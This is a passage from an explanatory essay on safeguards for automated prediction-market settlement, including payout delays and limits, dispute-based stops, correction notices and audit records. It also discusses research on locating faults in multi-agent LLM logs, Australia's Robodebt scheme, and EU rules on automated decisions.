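Exchanges already impose some delay. One set of Kalshi contract terms requires settlement by the day after the contract expires, unless the outcome is under review. A dispute can lock up traders' money for hours or days longer, according to the trading site NexusFi. If the $345 million in the Iran peace market that Dina describes were all locked up, traders would lose about $47,000 a day in interest at a 5% annual rate. The real cost is probably lower, because headline figures for markets often include past trading.

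A milder option is to credit the winnings immediately but delay withdrawals. Kalshi's rulebook allowed it to suspend a withdrawal if the money was relevant to a pending investigation. Traders can keep trading with their winnings during the delay, but so can people who were paid by mistake. If they lose the money in another market, the exchange can't get it back from them.

An exchange can also limit how much it pays without a person's approval. The limit should apply to the combined payout of all contracts that rely on the same evidence. In the payroll example, three of the six contracts settle wrongly because of the figure of 87,000, so a limit of $50,000 per contract would let as much as $150,000 go to the wrong side. The drawback is that honest traders in large markets have to wait for a reviewer, even if everyone knows who won.

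Some warning signs should stop payments altogether, such as linked contracts that contradict one another or a sudden rise in error reports. Suppose an exchange settles 1,000 markets a day and traders dispute 0.4% of them, roughly the rate in Wen and colleagues' Polymarket data, for an average of four disputes a day. If disputes arise independently, ten or more will occur on about 0.8% of days, so a rule that stops payments at ten disputes would cause about three false stops a year. Real disputes come in clusters, so false stops would probably be more common.

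Stopping everything would delay about 1,000 markets each time. It would be better to pause only the markets that share a source, a contract template or a model version with the suspect ones. A complaint about the 49ers would have paused the other markets on NFL win totals but not the weather markets. Someone who wants a delay could file false complaints. A refundable deposit would discourage that, but it would also discourage honest traders with little money.

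If an exchange also halts trading, traders can't sell while the price moves against them, so the exchange should publish in advance what triggers a halt. In February 2026, Kalshi halted a market on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later settled it at the last price before his death. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the contract's rules already covered death. Kalshi moved only afterwards to add a rule to its general rulebook allowing it to halt trading when it reasonably believed the subject of a contract had died or was about to die.

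Even if the judge can't release the money, the payout program should check for itself that the delay has passed, the amount is within the limit and no stop applies. At Kalshi, a clearing house moves the money, but it does so on the exchange's instructions. A payer that only follows instructions will also pay out on wrong decisions. With its own checks in place, an attacker who controls the judge couldn't get a payment above the limit or before the delay ends. The checks have very little effect on honest traders beyond an occasional technical hold-up.

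### Telling others about a correction

Reversing a payment doesn't correct the decisions that other people and programs have based on it. In the earlier example, an agent bought 1,000 contracts on an interest-rate cut because the payroll contract had settled as No. The agent can reconsider that purchase only if it learns of the correction and has a record of why it bought the contracts. A correction notice should identify the corrected contract, give the old and new answers, and link to the evidence. The exchange should send the notice to everyone at once, because a trader who saw it early could profit at the others' expense.

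Underdog, a fantasy sports company that offers contracts from other exchanges, doesn't re-settle trades itself, according to its *Settlement Issues & Disputes*. If the exchange confirms a correction, Underdog applies it to customers' accounts without being asked. Kalshi, however, ignores corrections to a game's statistics that come 24 hours or more after the game ends. This gives traders certainty, but anyone whose winning statistic is confirmed on the second day still loses. Correction notices also move prices, which can hurt people who traded in good faith on the old answer.

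### Records and the search for the faulty step

Investigators can find the cause of a wrong settlement only if the system kept the right records.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A copy of each source, with the time of retrieval | Whether the source was wrong or changed later |
| The settlement rules and every dated clarification | Which wording applied when people traded |
| The model version, prompt and settings | Whether an update changed the answers |
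| Every message between agents | Where a date or qualifier disappeared |
| Each judge's answer, confidence and vote | Whether the judges agreed before they read one another's views |
| Approvals, holds and payments | Who could have stopped the money |

The agents shouldn't be able to edit these records. The exchange should keep them for at least as long as traders can bring claims, which was two years under Kalshi's rulebook. The rulebook required Kalshi to keep trading data for five years, but that data doesn't show why a market settled as No.

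Delphi offers a more elaborate record. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, market creators can choose an open-source model that runs in a reproducible environment and produces a receipt. Anyone can rerun the model to check the answer. If the answers match, that proves the model gave that answer to that input, but the input could still be a page with false information.

Finding the fault by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error makes the system fail. The best method tested in the 2025 paper found the right agent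 in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Finding the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times, and picking any of its turns counts as correct.

Newer methods do better but still have trouble finding the exact step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces EMFA, which traces how an error spreads through the log. EMFA had the best step accuracy of the methods tested, but every method was markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. The results below are from one configuration, in which a language model screened the logs directly.

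| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| From a hand-built system | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| From automatically generated systems | 42.1% | 29.4% |

These percentages are imprecise because Who&When is small. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports 58 logs from the hand-built system and 126 from the generated ones. The 19.0% is 11 correct answers out of 58, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 31%.

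A newer collection, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. For each one, its creators planted an error in a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes it much clearer that the marked step caused the failure, although planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Some failures, like the one in the payroll case, have more than one cause. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some cases in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, and it also measures how often a method comes within one or three steps of a correct answer. A near miss is still useful because it leads a person to the right part of the log.

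In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), three evaluators review the judge's diagnosis, but their review may add little because they all run on the same model as the judge and may share its mistakes.

Settlement chains should be easier to investigate than these logs, which come from open-ended tasks. An investigator can trace a figure to its recorded source and rerun the chain with one message changed. Each version needs several runs, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the judge answers No in 19 of 20 runs of the original, and Yes in 18 of 20 when the message is changed to give 112,000 as the first published figure, then that message was decisive.

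Investigators usually know the right answer once a settlement has been successfully disputed, but they may not know it for other decisions. *BLADE* (2026) tests this harder situation by withholding the correct answer from every method it compares. After finding the fault, investigators still have to recover from the failure. Meiklejohn lists recovery procedures and long-term collections of failure data among the things the field still lacked in April 2026.

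### Credit, insurance claims and public benefits

Separating the authority to decide from the authority to pay, keeping good records, and sending correction notices all work well for these decisions. Delays need more thought, because waiting a day costs a trader some interest, but a late benefit payment can mean missed rent. When an agency plans to stop a benefit or collect a debt, it should wait until someone has reviewed the case and keep paying any benefit in the meantime.

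A stop triggered by complaints works much less well when no traders are looking for mistakes. A refused applicant may not know which data led to the refusal, or may lack the documents or time to challenge it. If 1,000 people are wrongly refused and 5% appeal, the agency sees only 50 complaints. Like an exchange, it also needs to check a random sample of its automatic decisions.

Even a careful check can't always find the right answer. An investigator can normally establish whether a person qualified for a benefit or whether a policy covered a burst pipe. But a lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. It can estimate how often such applicants repay by approving a small random sample of those it would otherwise refuse. If it lends $1,000 each to 100 of them and 20 repay nothing, it loses $20,000, minus any interest the others pay.

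Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen without such safeguards. It used a simple formula, not AI, to identify people who might have been overpaid benefits. The formula spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. The scheme could then treat this person as having hidden income while unemployed. As in the payroll case, the figure was accurate but didn't measure what the decision depended on, which here was the person's actual income in each fortnight.

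People who received a debt notice had to disprove it, often with payslips several years old. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

From 2017, some people won appeals before an administrative tribunal, whose members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher forum, the tribunal didn't publish them, and the scheme continued for more than two years. A right of appeal therefore corrects only individual cases unless a successful appeal triggers a review of every decision that used the same method. An exchange that found one wrong NFL settlement would have the same reason to check its other NFL settlements.

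### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

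The rules on consumer loans are more specific. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision if a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, rate people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The high-risk list doesn't include handling insurance claims or settling prediction markets. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can override or stop them, and must help those people avoid relying too much on the output. Organizations that use the systems must have trained people with real authority oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect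 in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses named above.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but it doesn't give them a general right of appeal, so applicants will still depend on the GDPR and national law to challenge a decision. Organizations must keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it. An applicant who discovers a wrong refusal after a year could therefore find that the organization has deleted the records needed to explain it. Disputes can go back even further, as they did for the many Robodebt recipients who had to account for income from years earlier.
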